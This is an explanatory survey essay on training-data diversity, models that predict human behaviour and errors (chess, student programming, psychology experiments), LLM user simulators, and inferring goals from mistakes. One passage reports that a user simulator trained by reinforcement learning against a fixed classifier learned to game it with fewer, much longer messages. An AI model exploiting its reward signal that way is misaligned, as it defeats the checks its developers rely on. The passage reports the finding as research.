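Raising the temperature is the simplest way to widen a model's range, but it also makes bad answers more likely. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the next-token probabilities of 14 language models. The models put most of the probability on a few good continuations and spread the rest over a long tail of good and bad ones. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail. Cutting off the tail removes good continuations along with bad ones, and these losses multiply over the course of an answer. If a cutoff drops 20% of the good continuations at each of ten points, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the good answers remain possible.

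Developers can instead change how the model learns from the same examples. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared several training objectives. Focal loss multiplies the usual negative log-likelihood by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model already gives to the demonstrated token. With γ set to 2, a token at 90% probability counts for 1% of its usual loss and a token at 10% counts for 81%, so training concentrates on patterns the model hasn't learned. GEM fits a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to the data, which leaves the unsharpened probabilities more spread out. The researchers' own method, TOFU, combines focal loss and GEM.

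The table shows results for OLMo-2-13B, a base model, after fine-tuning on one set of instructions and answers. Overlap measures shared wording between answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so a lower score means more diverse answers. An AI judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Training objective | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
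| No fine-tuning | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

TOFU kept most of the gain in quality and, on stories, all of the base model's variety. The last four rows use the same data, so much of the loss of variety under ordinary fine-tuning must come from how the model learns from its examples, not just from which examples it gets.

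On math, the extra variety lowered average accuracy. After TOFU training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model solved 88% of GSM8K problems at least once in several attempts, compared with 82% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its average success rate per attempt was 47%, down from 60% with ordinary fine-tuning. The trade-off is worthwhile only for a developer who can check which attempt is right.

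Using examples from more sources may also help later training. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which presents a model for telecommunications problems, compares training on examples from one AI teacher with training on examples from several. After fine-tuning, the model trained on several teachers' examples scored lower on both tests (68% against 72%, and 42% against 59%). After reinforcement learning, it scored higher on both (75% against 65%, and 75% against 73%). The paper credits the variety of teachers, which would give reinforcement learning more approaches to choose from. But the two sets of examples also differed in how the teachers produced their reasoning, so the comparison can't show that variety caused the improvement.

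## Can a model trained on experts predict the mistakes of ordinary people?

The behavior that expert data leave out includes mistakes, which a model built for a chess tutor or a programming class has to predict. Researchers have varied the training data to see what such a model needs. In chess they changed which players the model learned from, and in programming they changed how much of each student's work the data included.

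### Chess models trained on one level of skill

Each of the nine original Maia models learned from players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100 band to the 1900 band. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even the worst pairing, the 1900 model predicting players rated 1100, matched 46% of moves. The best engine they tested, an open-source program called Leela that learned by playing against itself, did no better than that on any group of players. Earlier, weaker versions of Leela didn't predict weak players especially well either.

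Maia predicts a player's move without looking ahead. When the researchers added a search through possible continuations, as strong engines do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested several of the models on broader groups of players. The table shows how often each model's most likely move was the one the person played.

| Model | Players rated below 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
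|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2, trained on the original Maia data | 51.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2, trained on more data | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Training on stronger players lowered accuracy by 3 points for the weakest group and raised it by more than 7 for the strongest. The loss is fairly small because players at different levels often choose the same move. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move 65% of the time. But none of these models learned only from experts. About 10% of Lichess players have ratings above 2000, so Maia 1900 is a model of good amateurs, and a model of grandmasters would probably predict beginners' moves less accurately.

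Maia 1100 is better at picking a weak player's move, but it may not assign better probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. On a different set of positions, Maia 1900 had a lower perplexity than Maia 1100 for all three groups, including the weakest (4.44 against 5.05). Tang and colleagues don't explain why.

Maia-2 is a single model for all skill levels that takes both players' ratings as input, so it is an example of quality conditioning. When trained on the same collection of games as the original models, it roughly matched or beat the best of the three Maia models in the table for every group. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because Maia-2 has a different design and could also use games between players of unequal skill. Still, it shows that a model can learn from players of all levels without losing accuracy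 at any one level, as long as it is given their ratings.

Pooling also made the predictions more consistent from one level to the next. A tutor would expect the chance of finding the best move to rise with skill. The probability Maia-2 gave the best move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the nine separate models. In one puzzle, two of the separate models showed the reverse, with Maia 1100 finding the winning move and Maia 1700 missing it.

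### Maia-3 and the limit on accuracy

Most games on Lichess are between players of middling skill, so a random sample would cover every level but teach a model little about the weakest and strongest players. To train Maia-3, released in May 2026, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) sorted games into 22 rating bins and took at most 10 per bin from every 20,000 games, so the model trained on each level about equally often.

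Maia-3 represents a player's rating as a blend of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the model learns. One stands for a rating of 0 and the other for a rating of 5000. For a rating of k, the blend is

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

The model represents a player rated 1500 as 70% weak and 30% strong. Similar ratings get similar embeddings, so games at one rating also help the model predict how players at nearby ratings will play.

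*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained to process a chess game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign.

On the same test positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia model closest to the player's rating. No model could reach 100%, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, and the same person may choose differently on another day. A model that names one move can't be right more often than people play the most popular move. In the invented chess position, half the novices play the good move, so even a perfect model of novices would be right only 50% of the time.

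Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy for weak and mid-level players levels off at about 50% because their play is simple but inconsistent. In their tests, making the model larger helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. But more information makes some of the apparent inconsistency predictable. Giving a small version of Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. The limit depends on how much information the model has about the player and the game, and nobody has measured exactly where it is.

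### The likeliest move and the chance of a blunder

A model trained on people of every skill level can still predict too few mistakes. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a model on 117 million games by players of all levels, giving it the players' ratings, the last 20 moves and the clock. The model, released in August 2026, matched 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4% by those rated 1900 to 1999. But the paper reports, without giving a figure, that blunders are "systematically underpredicted". It attributes this to their rarity, which gives them little weight in training.

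Rarity alone should not cause this, because a model that fits the data well gives a blunder made by 3% of players a probability of 3%. The blunder disappears when the model outputs only its most likely move. The table shows how a perfect model of the invented novices would behave under each rule.

| How the model chooses | Good move | Common mistake | Blunder | Matches a novice's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
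| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Sampling by probability | 50% | 40% | 10% | 42% |

Sampling reproduces the novices' error rate exactly but matches fewer of their individual moves, so a developer who judges models only by matched moves will prefer the rule that never makes a mistake. The problem is worse when people err in many ways. If 30% of players blunder but split evenly among ten different bad moves, each bad move has only a 3% chance of being played, even though the total risk of a blunder is high.

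To find out whether a model gives blunders the right probability, researchers have to look at its sampled moves. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, did this with two models trained on the same games, only one of which could see the clock. They compared blunder rates in positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left:

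| Source of the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Model with the clock | 11.4% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |
| Model with the clock, told there was plenty of time | 9.0% |

Most of the shortfall arose because the model had no clock information. It averaged rushed and unhurried play, so it made too few errors in time trouble and played slightly worse than people when they had plenty of time. Adding the clock raised the share of matched moves by only 0.7 percentage points overall, so that measure would have made the improvement look minor. But matching the average blunder rate does not prove that the model blunders in the same positions as people.

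Another reason the Maia models miss many of these errors is that their developers remove moves made after a player's clock drops below 30 seconds, because they consider such moves noisy. But people play worst when they are short of time. In Dziwniel and Lu's data, human moves were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the engine's choice when there was plenty of time, and 136 worse when time had nearly run out. Filtering out these moves can therefore remove much of the behavior that a model of human error should learn.

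A model can also make too many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people on Lichess, sampling its moves and asking it to play at the opponent's rating. It performed at 1134 against opponents rated about 1100, but at only 2136 against those rated about 2500. Always playing the most likely move for a 2500-rated player raised this to 2260. A version that looked ahead, and searched more in positions where a person would think longer, reached 2528. Strong players avoid blunders partly by calculating, and the model had learned their moves but not all of the calculation behind them.

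A tutor may only need to know that a student is likely to make a mistake, not which one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate model to predict blunders, defined as moves that lower the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 67.7% of the time given only the board, and 71.7% when also given details such as the players' ratings, the time left and an engine's evaluation. It did far better at this task than the researchers' move-prediction models.

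Half the moves in the test were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. Blunders are rarer in real games, which makes the model's blunder warnings less reliable. If 10% of moves were blunders and the model were equally accurate on blunders and other moves, only about 22% of its warnings would be right. Predicting a group was easier than predicting one person. For common positions, a similar model could tell with 76.9% accuracy whether more than 10% of players had blundered.

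### What finished programs leave out

A record of a chess game includes every move, good or bad, but a finished program usually doesn't show the mistakes its author fixed. The Pencil Code data let Ross and colleagues test what is lost by keeping only finished programs. The data contain 3.8 million traces from more than a million students between 2015 and 2024, including failed attempts but not every keystroke.

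The researchers trained models on full traces, on final programs, and on synthetic traces, which build up each final program by adding lines. They used the synthetic traces to test whether the model needs students' real edits or whether any sequence of program versions would do. For both the real and the synthetic traces, they also made a version with the same number of unique tokens as the final programs. Each model learned an embedding for every student, so it could take individual habits into account.

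The table extends the earlier comparison of final programs to new students and new assignments, again using BLEU scores for the one-billion-parameter models.

| Test case | Trained on final programs | Trained on traces, same token count |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar student and assignment, new combination | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, familiar assignment | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Familiar student, new assignment | 0.042 | 0.059 |

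Training on traces helped in every case, but the gains were modest and uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.013 in the first two rows. Both models did badly on new assignments. With a smaller, 124-million-parameter model, training on traces didn't clearly improve the overlap for familiar students and assignments, but it made the final programs more varied.

The models differ more in how well they predict the way students work. Ross and colleagues count an edit as backtracking if it takes the program further from the student's final version. A model trained only on final programs has no examples of this, and neither does one trained on the synthetic traces, which only add lines. When the model trained on real traces generated its own, the amount of backtracking in them correlated with how much the actual students backtracked, especially on common assignments.

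Using the model's internal activity partway through a trace, simple classifiers could also predict better than chance whether the student would backtrack later, how many more attempts they would make and how much longer they would spend. Most of these predictions got worse when the researchers swapped in another student's embedding. Learning a new student's embedding from one trace improved the model's predictions, and the overlap scores stopped rising after about four traces.

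The researchers then tested whether the model could help students recover from errors. They gave it a student's work up to a version that failed to run and had it continue the trace. The model trained on real traces ended with a working program 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 39% to 45% for the one trained on synthetic traces. A third model, trained on synthetic traces that could also delete lines anywhere, succeeded 40% to 41% of the time, so being able to delete code was not enough to close the gap. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is because random edits are spread evenly across a program, whereas students make more mistakes in some parts than in others.

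When the student's embedding was replaced with that of a strong student, the model produced working programs more often, but its output looked less like what the original student went on to write. A tutoring system may therefore need one setting to suggest a repair and another to predict what the student will try. The test counted a program as working if it ran without an error, even if it drew the wrong picture, and the researchers didn't try the repairs with students. The recovery comparison also used the full trace sets rather than the ones with matched token counts, so part of the gap may come from the amount of data.

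### Inventing mistakes when real ones are scarce

Few subjects have millions of recorded attempts, and labeling the misconceptions behind wrong answers takes expert teachers' time. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, developed a method called MISTAKE that generates examples without any recorded student errors. It works in four steps:

1. A language model invents wrong answers to a math question.
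2. For each wrong answer, a model proposes a misconception that could explain it.
3. Another model answers the question as a student with that misconception would.
4. If this produces the same wrong answer, the example gets extra weight in training. If it produces the right answer, the method discards the example.

For instance, the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. A student who thinks that "range" means the largest number would answer 17. If the model proposes that misconception to explain the answer 17, and the simulated student also answers 17, the explanation is probably good. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on such examples, used the fine-tuned model to generate better ones, and repeated the process.

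The researchers used 1,857 school math questions with wrong options and misconceptions written by teachers, and held out 30% of the questions for validation and testing. Given a misconception, the original model chose the matching wrong option 40.8% of the time, and training raised this to 44.4%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would score 33%, so the model was still a weak simulator of students. The method helped more with inventing wrong options for tests, raising the share that matched a teacher's option from 22.6% to 37.1%.

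Being good at math did not make a model equally good at simulating errors. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions but chose the wrong answer that matched a given misconception only 66.3% of the time. Newer models may do better. The test included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training contributes to this gap.

MISTAKE also depends on which errors the original model treats as plausible. A misconception can pass the consistency check even if hardly any student holds it, and the teachers' options show which errors experts expect, not how often students make them. A developer would still need records of real students' answers to give each mistake the right probability.

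## How well do language models stand in for real users and research participants?

Models trained on chess games or student programs predict one kind of behavior, but researchers also use general language models to stand in for people. These models answer surveys, take part in psychology experiments, or act as user simulators, which play the human side of a conversation so that developers can test or train an assistant. These uses require ordinary human behavior, including mistakes, but researchers usually use assistant models, which developers have trained to be correct and helpful.

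### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* measured the effect of that training with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript records one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they chose. In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a word such as "seaplane" existed in English and another if it didn't. The researchers scored each model by the negative log-likelihood it assigned to each human response, given everything before it in the transcript.

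One study compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions, reporting differences as effect sizes (the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation). Instruction-tuned models predicted people worse than their base models by 0.11 on average, and models trained for reasoning did worse by 0.14. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect, but the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning.

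The gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so a wider gap doesn't by itself mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

In experiments with a fixed set of options, post-training changed which answers the models ranked first as well as making their predictions too sharp. Post-trained models named people's actual choices less often than base models did, and sharpening alone would not cause this because it leaves the top-ranked answer the same. In the invented chess position, a perfect model of the novices gives the three moves probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% and scores 0.94 nats. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 60%, 38% and 2% and worsens the score to 1.02, but the top-ranked move stays the same and still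 matches half the novices' moves.

The researchers suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people show, though they didn't test this directly. The chat format doesn't explain the instruction-tuned models' worse predictions, because the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Adding it made those predictions even worse.

The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the person's age, gender, nationality and education, but this didn't help. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and it was negligible even in experiments where behavior is known to change with age. They didn't test why, but one likely reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices, which probably predict the next one better than nationality does.

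Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur is a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection. It predicted people better on experiments outside its training data, with an average effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This is probably because it was trained on what people did, right or wrong, while assistants are trained on answers chosen for quality. Some of the gain may also come from training on the same transcript format that the new experiments use.

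Ordinary post-training changes the objective as well as the data, so these results can't show how much of the harm comes from training on expert answers. The researchers didn't run a direct test, which would fine-tune two copies of a base model with the same objective, one on human choices and the other on correct answers to the same questions.

### Giving opinions and estimating them

Post-trained models can be the better choice in opinion research. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, argue that studies disagree partly because researchers use models for two different tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time and the researcher adds up the answers, while in estimation the model states what share of people would choose each option.

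They tried both on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The models had to match the answers of the whole sample and of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, the models answered in free text, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's options. The scores below measure how far the models' answers would have to move along the scale of options to match the real distribution, so lower is better. A guess that every option is equally popular scores 0.582.

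| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at emulation in every case, and the two larger post-trained models were better at estimation. When the post-trained 32B model answered as individuals, it did worse than a guess that every answer is equally popular, but it had the best score in the table when it estimated the shares directly. It clearly still had information about public opinion, but the people it simulated didn't reflect that information.

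The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base models', even at a temperature of 1.5, which fits the loss of diversity during post-training. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, as a stereotype would. The base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size but matched the real pattern of differences more closely.

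The base models lead in emulation but are still inaccurate. Another measure counts the share of answers in the wrong category, regardless of how far off they are. By that measure, the base models' simulated answers scored between 0.248 and 0.274, close to the 0.271 for treating all options as equally popular. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimation, scored 0.142. A researcher who needs only the percentages would therefore do better to ask a strong assistant for them, while one who needs varied individual answers has more reason to use a base model.

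The base and post-trained models again differ in both training data and training objective, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The prompts differed too, since the base models were given an interview transcript to continue and the post-trained models were told to play a participant.

### When assistants play users

A model simulating a user must explain what the user wants, respond to an assistant and stop at the right time, not just give an opinion. To test how well an assistant model can play the user, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) in *ChatBench* first had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning, with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

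People introduced errors that the AI didn't make on its own. In more than 300 conversations, someone working with GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 69% of them, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and such messages often left out something essential.

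When the researchers had GPT-4o play the user, it failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how often a person and an assistant would reach the right answer together. They then fine-tuned it on the real conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well different predictions of per-question accuracy correlated with real users' accuracy.

| Source of the prediction | GPT-4o as assistant | Llama 3.1 8B as assistant |
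|---|---|---|
| The assistant answering alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, prompted | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Adding a user simulated by prompting made the predictions worse than having no user. Fine-tuning the simulator more than made up the loss. The fine-tuned simulator started from the same model and used the same prompts, so the gain comes from imitating real users. That model had already been post-trained as an assistant, so this earlier training can't have made such imitation impossible.

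*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in customer service. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o agent to carry out retail tasks, such as returning an order. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time, on average, with simulated users. It succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants.

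The averages are similar, but the differences are larger within groups of tasks. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may well succeed on the sixth.

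The simulated users also behaved differently and failed for different reasons:

| Measure | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|
| User messages with polite phrases | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| User messages with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Failures caused mainly by the user | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Failures caused mainly by the agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |

The last two rows come from 45 failed conversations of each kind, so they are rough estimates. But they suggest that a developer relying on simulated users would spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping people who misunderstand a task or complete only part of it.

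The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its success rates were off by 11.7 percentage points on average for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Asking the simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups with the largest errors, so better prompts can fix part of the problem.

More detailed prompts can widen other differences between simulated and real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulation methods with 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to be "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. Simulated users generally gave more praise, expressed more joy and disclosed more about themselves, all of which could make an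 assistant look better than it is.

### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Developers can also train a simulator on what users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Their model, UserLM, receives the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, and learns to predict either the user's next message or a marker that ends the conversation. This is behavior cloning on broad data, since the messages include vague requests, typing errors and second attempts.

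An AI-text detector rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human on average, compared with 80% for UserLM and 3% for GPT-4o playing a user. GPT-4o also often reverted to the assistant's role. In one test, the assistant responded to the user's question by saying it didn't know and asking the user for the answer. GPT-4o, as the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, versus 6% for UserLM.

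The researchers trained UserLM from a base model and compared it with versions that started from an instruction-tuned one. On users' messages from a separate collection, the 8-billion-parameter model that started from the instruction-tuned version had a perplexity of 27.25, while starting from the base model gave 14.92 or lower. The final stage of training was the same, so the difference comes from the earlier post-training, but the comparison can't show whether that training's data or its objective was responsible.

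Before any training on users' messages, however, the instruction-tuned model predicted them better than the base model did. With the user's goal in the prompt, its perplexity on those messages was 36.3, compared with 40.9 for the base model, perhaps because it had already been trained on the chat format. A base model may therefore make a better user simulator only after it is trained on users' messages.

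A GPT-4o assistant solved 57.4% of a set of math and programming tasks when UserLM played the user, and 74.6% when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. But UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the required information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands that weren't part of the task, so it probably caused some of the assistant's failures.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to correct this with a new model, UserLM-2.0. They first fine-tuned a model on users' messages, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

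reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0, which cancels the whole reward, if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts writing as the assistant. Otherwise it is 1. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier judges the messages more likely to be real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation once it has conveyed every requirement, and subtracts 0.2 if it ends the conversation too early.

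The researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps. When they kept the classifier fixed, the simulator soon learned to get perfect scores by writing fewer and much longer messages, which made it less natural on other tests.

The researchers call a simulated conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the task and is misclassified by at least one of three detectors.

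| User | Requirements conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The two UserLM-2.0 rows show that reinforcement learning improved on imitation mostly by making the simulator better at staying on task and ending at the right time. The small rise in the share of conversations that a detector classified as real is misleading, because two of the three detectors could distinguish them from real ones more easily after reinforcement learning. The strictest detector, trained on each simulator's own habits, gave the conversations an average 25% probability of being real before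 reinforcement learning and 9% after. Complex tasks also remain difficult. When a task had seven requirements, only 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

### Realistic conversations and realistic results

Individual messages can look human even if the overall mix of behavior is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) grouped conversations by how users make requests, give background and respond to the assistant. They then compared how often each group occurred among real users and among 24 simulators, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two matched sets of real coding conversations differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246.

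Larger models weren't consistently closer to real users. UserLM had the lowest score on writing tasks, at 0.411, though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen base model was also closer to real users than its post-trained version. A mix of conversations from two simulators with complementary behavior was closer to real users than conversations from either simulator alone.

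None of this guarantees that an assistant will succeed as often with simulated users as with real ones. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested that separately, using 483 conversations in which people asked a GPT-5.2 agent for help with airline bookings or retail orders. The agent succeeded in 61% of them. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between that rate and the agent's success rate with simulated users. For methods tested in two ways, the table gives the result from replaying real users' cases.

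| Simulator | Error in success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 21 |
| UserLM | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, plain prompt | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with personas written by a method called PPol | 22 |

UserLM was much less accurate than a prompted assistant of the same size, which adds to the doubt about the 57.4% figure. The last two rows use the same model with different prompts. A judge found it much harder to tell the PPol users from real ones than the users from the other prompt, yet the PPol users gave a worse estimate of the agent's success. A persona can make a simulated user sound natural but also make it more or less cooperative than real customers.

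Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, turns the habits seen in a real conversation into written instructions for the simulator and adds examples from other conversations. It cut the error from 21 points to 12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made no difference with GPT-5.4 mini and raised it from 21 to 35 with Llama. A simulator with the right overall success rate may still succeed and fail in the wrong conversations. GPT-5.4 mini with a plain prompt scored 0.56 for matching the outcomes of individual conversations, where random guessing scores about 0.5.

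### Models that remember too much

Some differences between models and people have little to do with expert data. Any language model can look back at all the text in its context, while a person who has read a page retains only part of it. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine post-trained models. On average, people could repeat a list of about seven digits, while every model could repeat lists of 20, the longest tested.

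Telling the models to imitate a human participant had no effect on this task. Reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few. Showing GPT-5.4 the full records of five participants made its scores more human-like when the records came from the same task, but had little effect when they came from a different test of short-term memory.

An enforced limit worked better. The researchers let a model write up to four short notes while it read, then made it answer from the notes alone. Four is roughly the number of items people can hold in mind at once. This brought the range of scores closer to people's on most tasks, most clearly on those testing short-term memory.

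The models still forgot in different ways. After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models told about human memory and 94% for models with four notes. The models told about human memory tended to reproduce the whole list with a digit or two changed, while those with four notes often cut the list short.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the limit would help a teacher choose between texts. They wrote several versions of ten short biographies and had 100 people answer questions about them from memory. Models without the limit tended to predict that readers would remember everything, so their predictions gave no basis for choosing one version over another. With the limit, the best model picked the text that people remembered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

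## What must a system know about human error to infer what people want?

A model may predict a person's next action without identifying the person's goal. An assistant has to identify the goal too, and people's actions don't always match their goals, because people press the wrong button, misjudge how long a job will take and give in to temptation. To infer a goal from an action, the assistant needs to know how often people with each possible goal would take that action.

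Suppose a user presses delete, and 90% of users in this situation want to keep the file. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it was a mistake:

P(keep | pressed) = P(pressed | keep) × P(keep) / P(pressed).

Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 100 want a file gone and 900 want to keep it. If 95% of the first group press delete and 1% of the second group press it by mistake, there are 95 deliberate presses and 9 mistaken ones, so the chance that a given press was a mistake is 9/104, or about 9%. If 10% of the second group press it by mistake, there are 90 mistaken presses, and the chance rises to 90/185, or about 49%.

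A system trained only on expert users might learn their 1% slip rate and apply it to everyone. It would then delete a novice's file with 91% confidence that the novice wanted it deleted, when the right figure was 51%. With a 9% chance of a mistake, asking first is worthwhile only if losing a wanted file is about 12 times as bad as answering a question, but with a 49% chance, the loss only has to be about twice as bad.

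### The Boltzmann assumption

Researchers call the inference of goals from behavior inverse reinforcement learning. They can't measure a slip rate for every possible action, so they usually assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action depends on its value to the person, U(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a)).

The constant β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, their choices approach perfection. The formula makes worse mistakes rarer. Suppose keeping a wanted file has a value of 0 and losing it has a value of −1. With a β of 2.2, the person loses the file 10% of the time. If losing it is twice as bad, with a value of −2, the rate falls to 1.2%.

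That is plausible for choices people think about, but someone may hit the wrong key just as often when the file is valuable. If the slip rate for the more valuable file is still 10%, a system that relies on the formula will estimate the chance that a deletion was a mistake at about 10% instead of 49%. A wrong deletion also does more damage in this case.

The formula also assigns higher values to more popular choices. In the invented chess position, 50% of novices choose the good move, 40% the common mistake and 10% the blunder. With a β of 1, these choices imply that the mistake is worth only 0.22 less than the good move, and the blunder 1.61 less. If the mistake is popular because it is tempting, it may be far worse than the formula implies.

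### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. It represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. With k set to 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

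In their example, someone heading for a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop and goes into the donut shop instead. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid it. A person may also walk toward a closed noodle shop because they believe it is open.

The researchers gave the model three walks by one fictional person, who chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the walk to the cafe as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is close to an even split, and there was no true answer to check their answers against.

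Evans and colleagues also point out that a model could predict a smoker's behavior well without identifying that the smoker wants to quit. Predicting behavior more accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a better account of what people want.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

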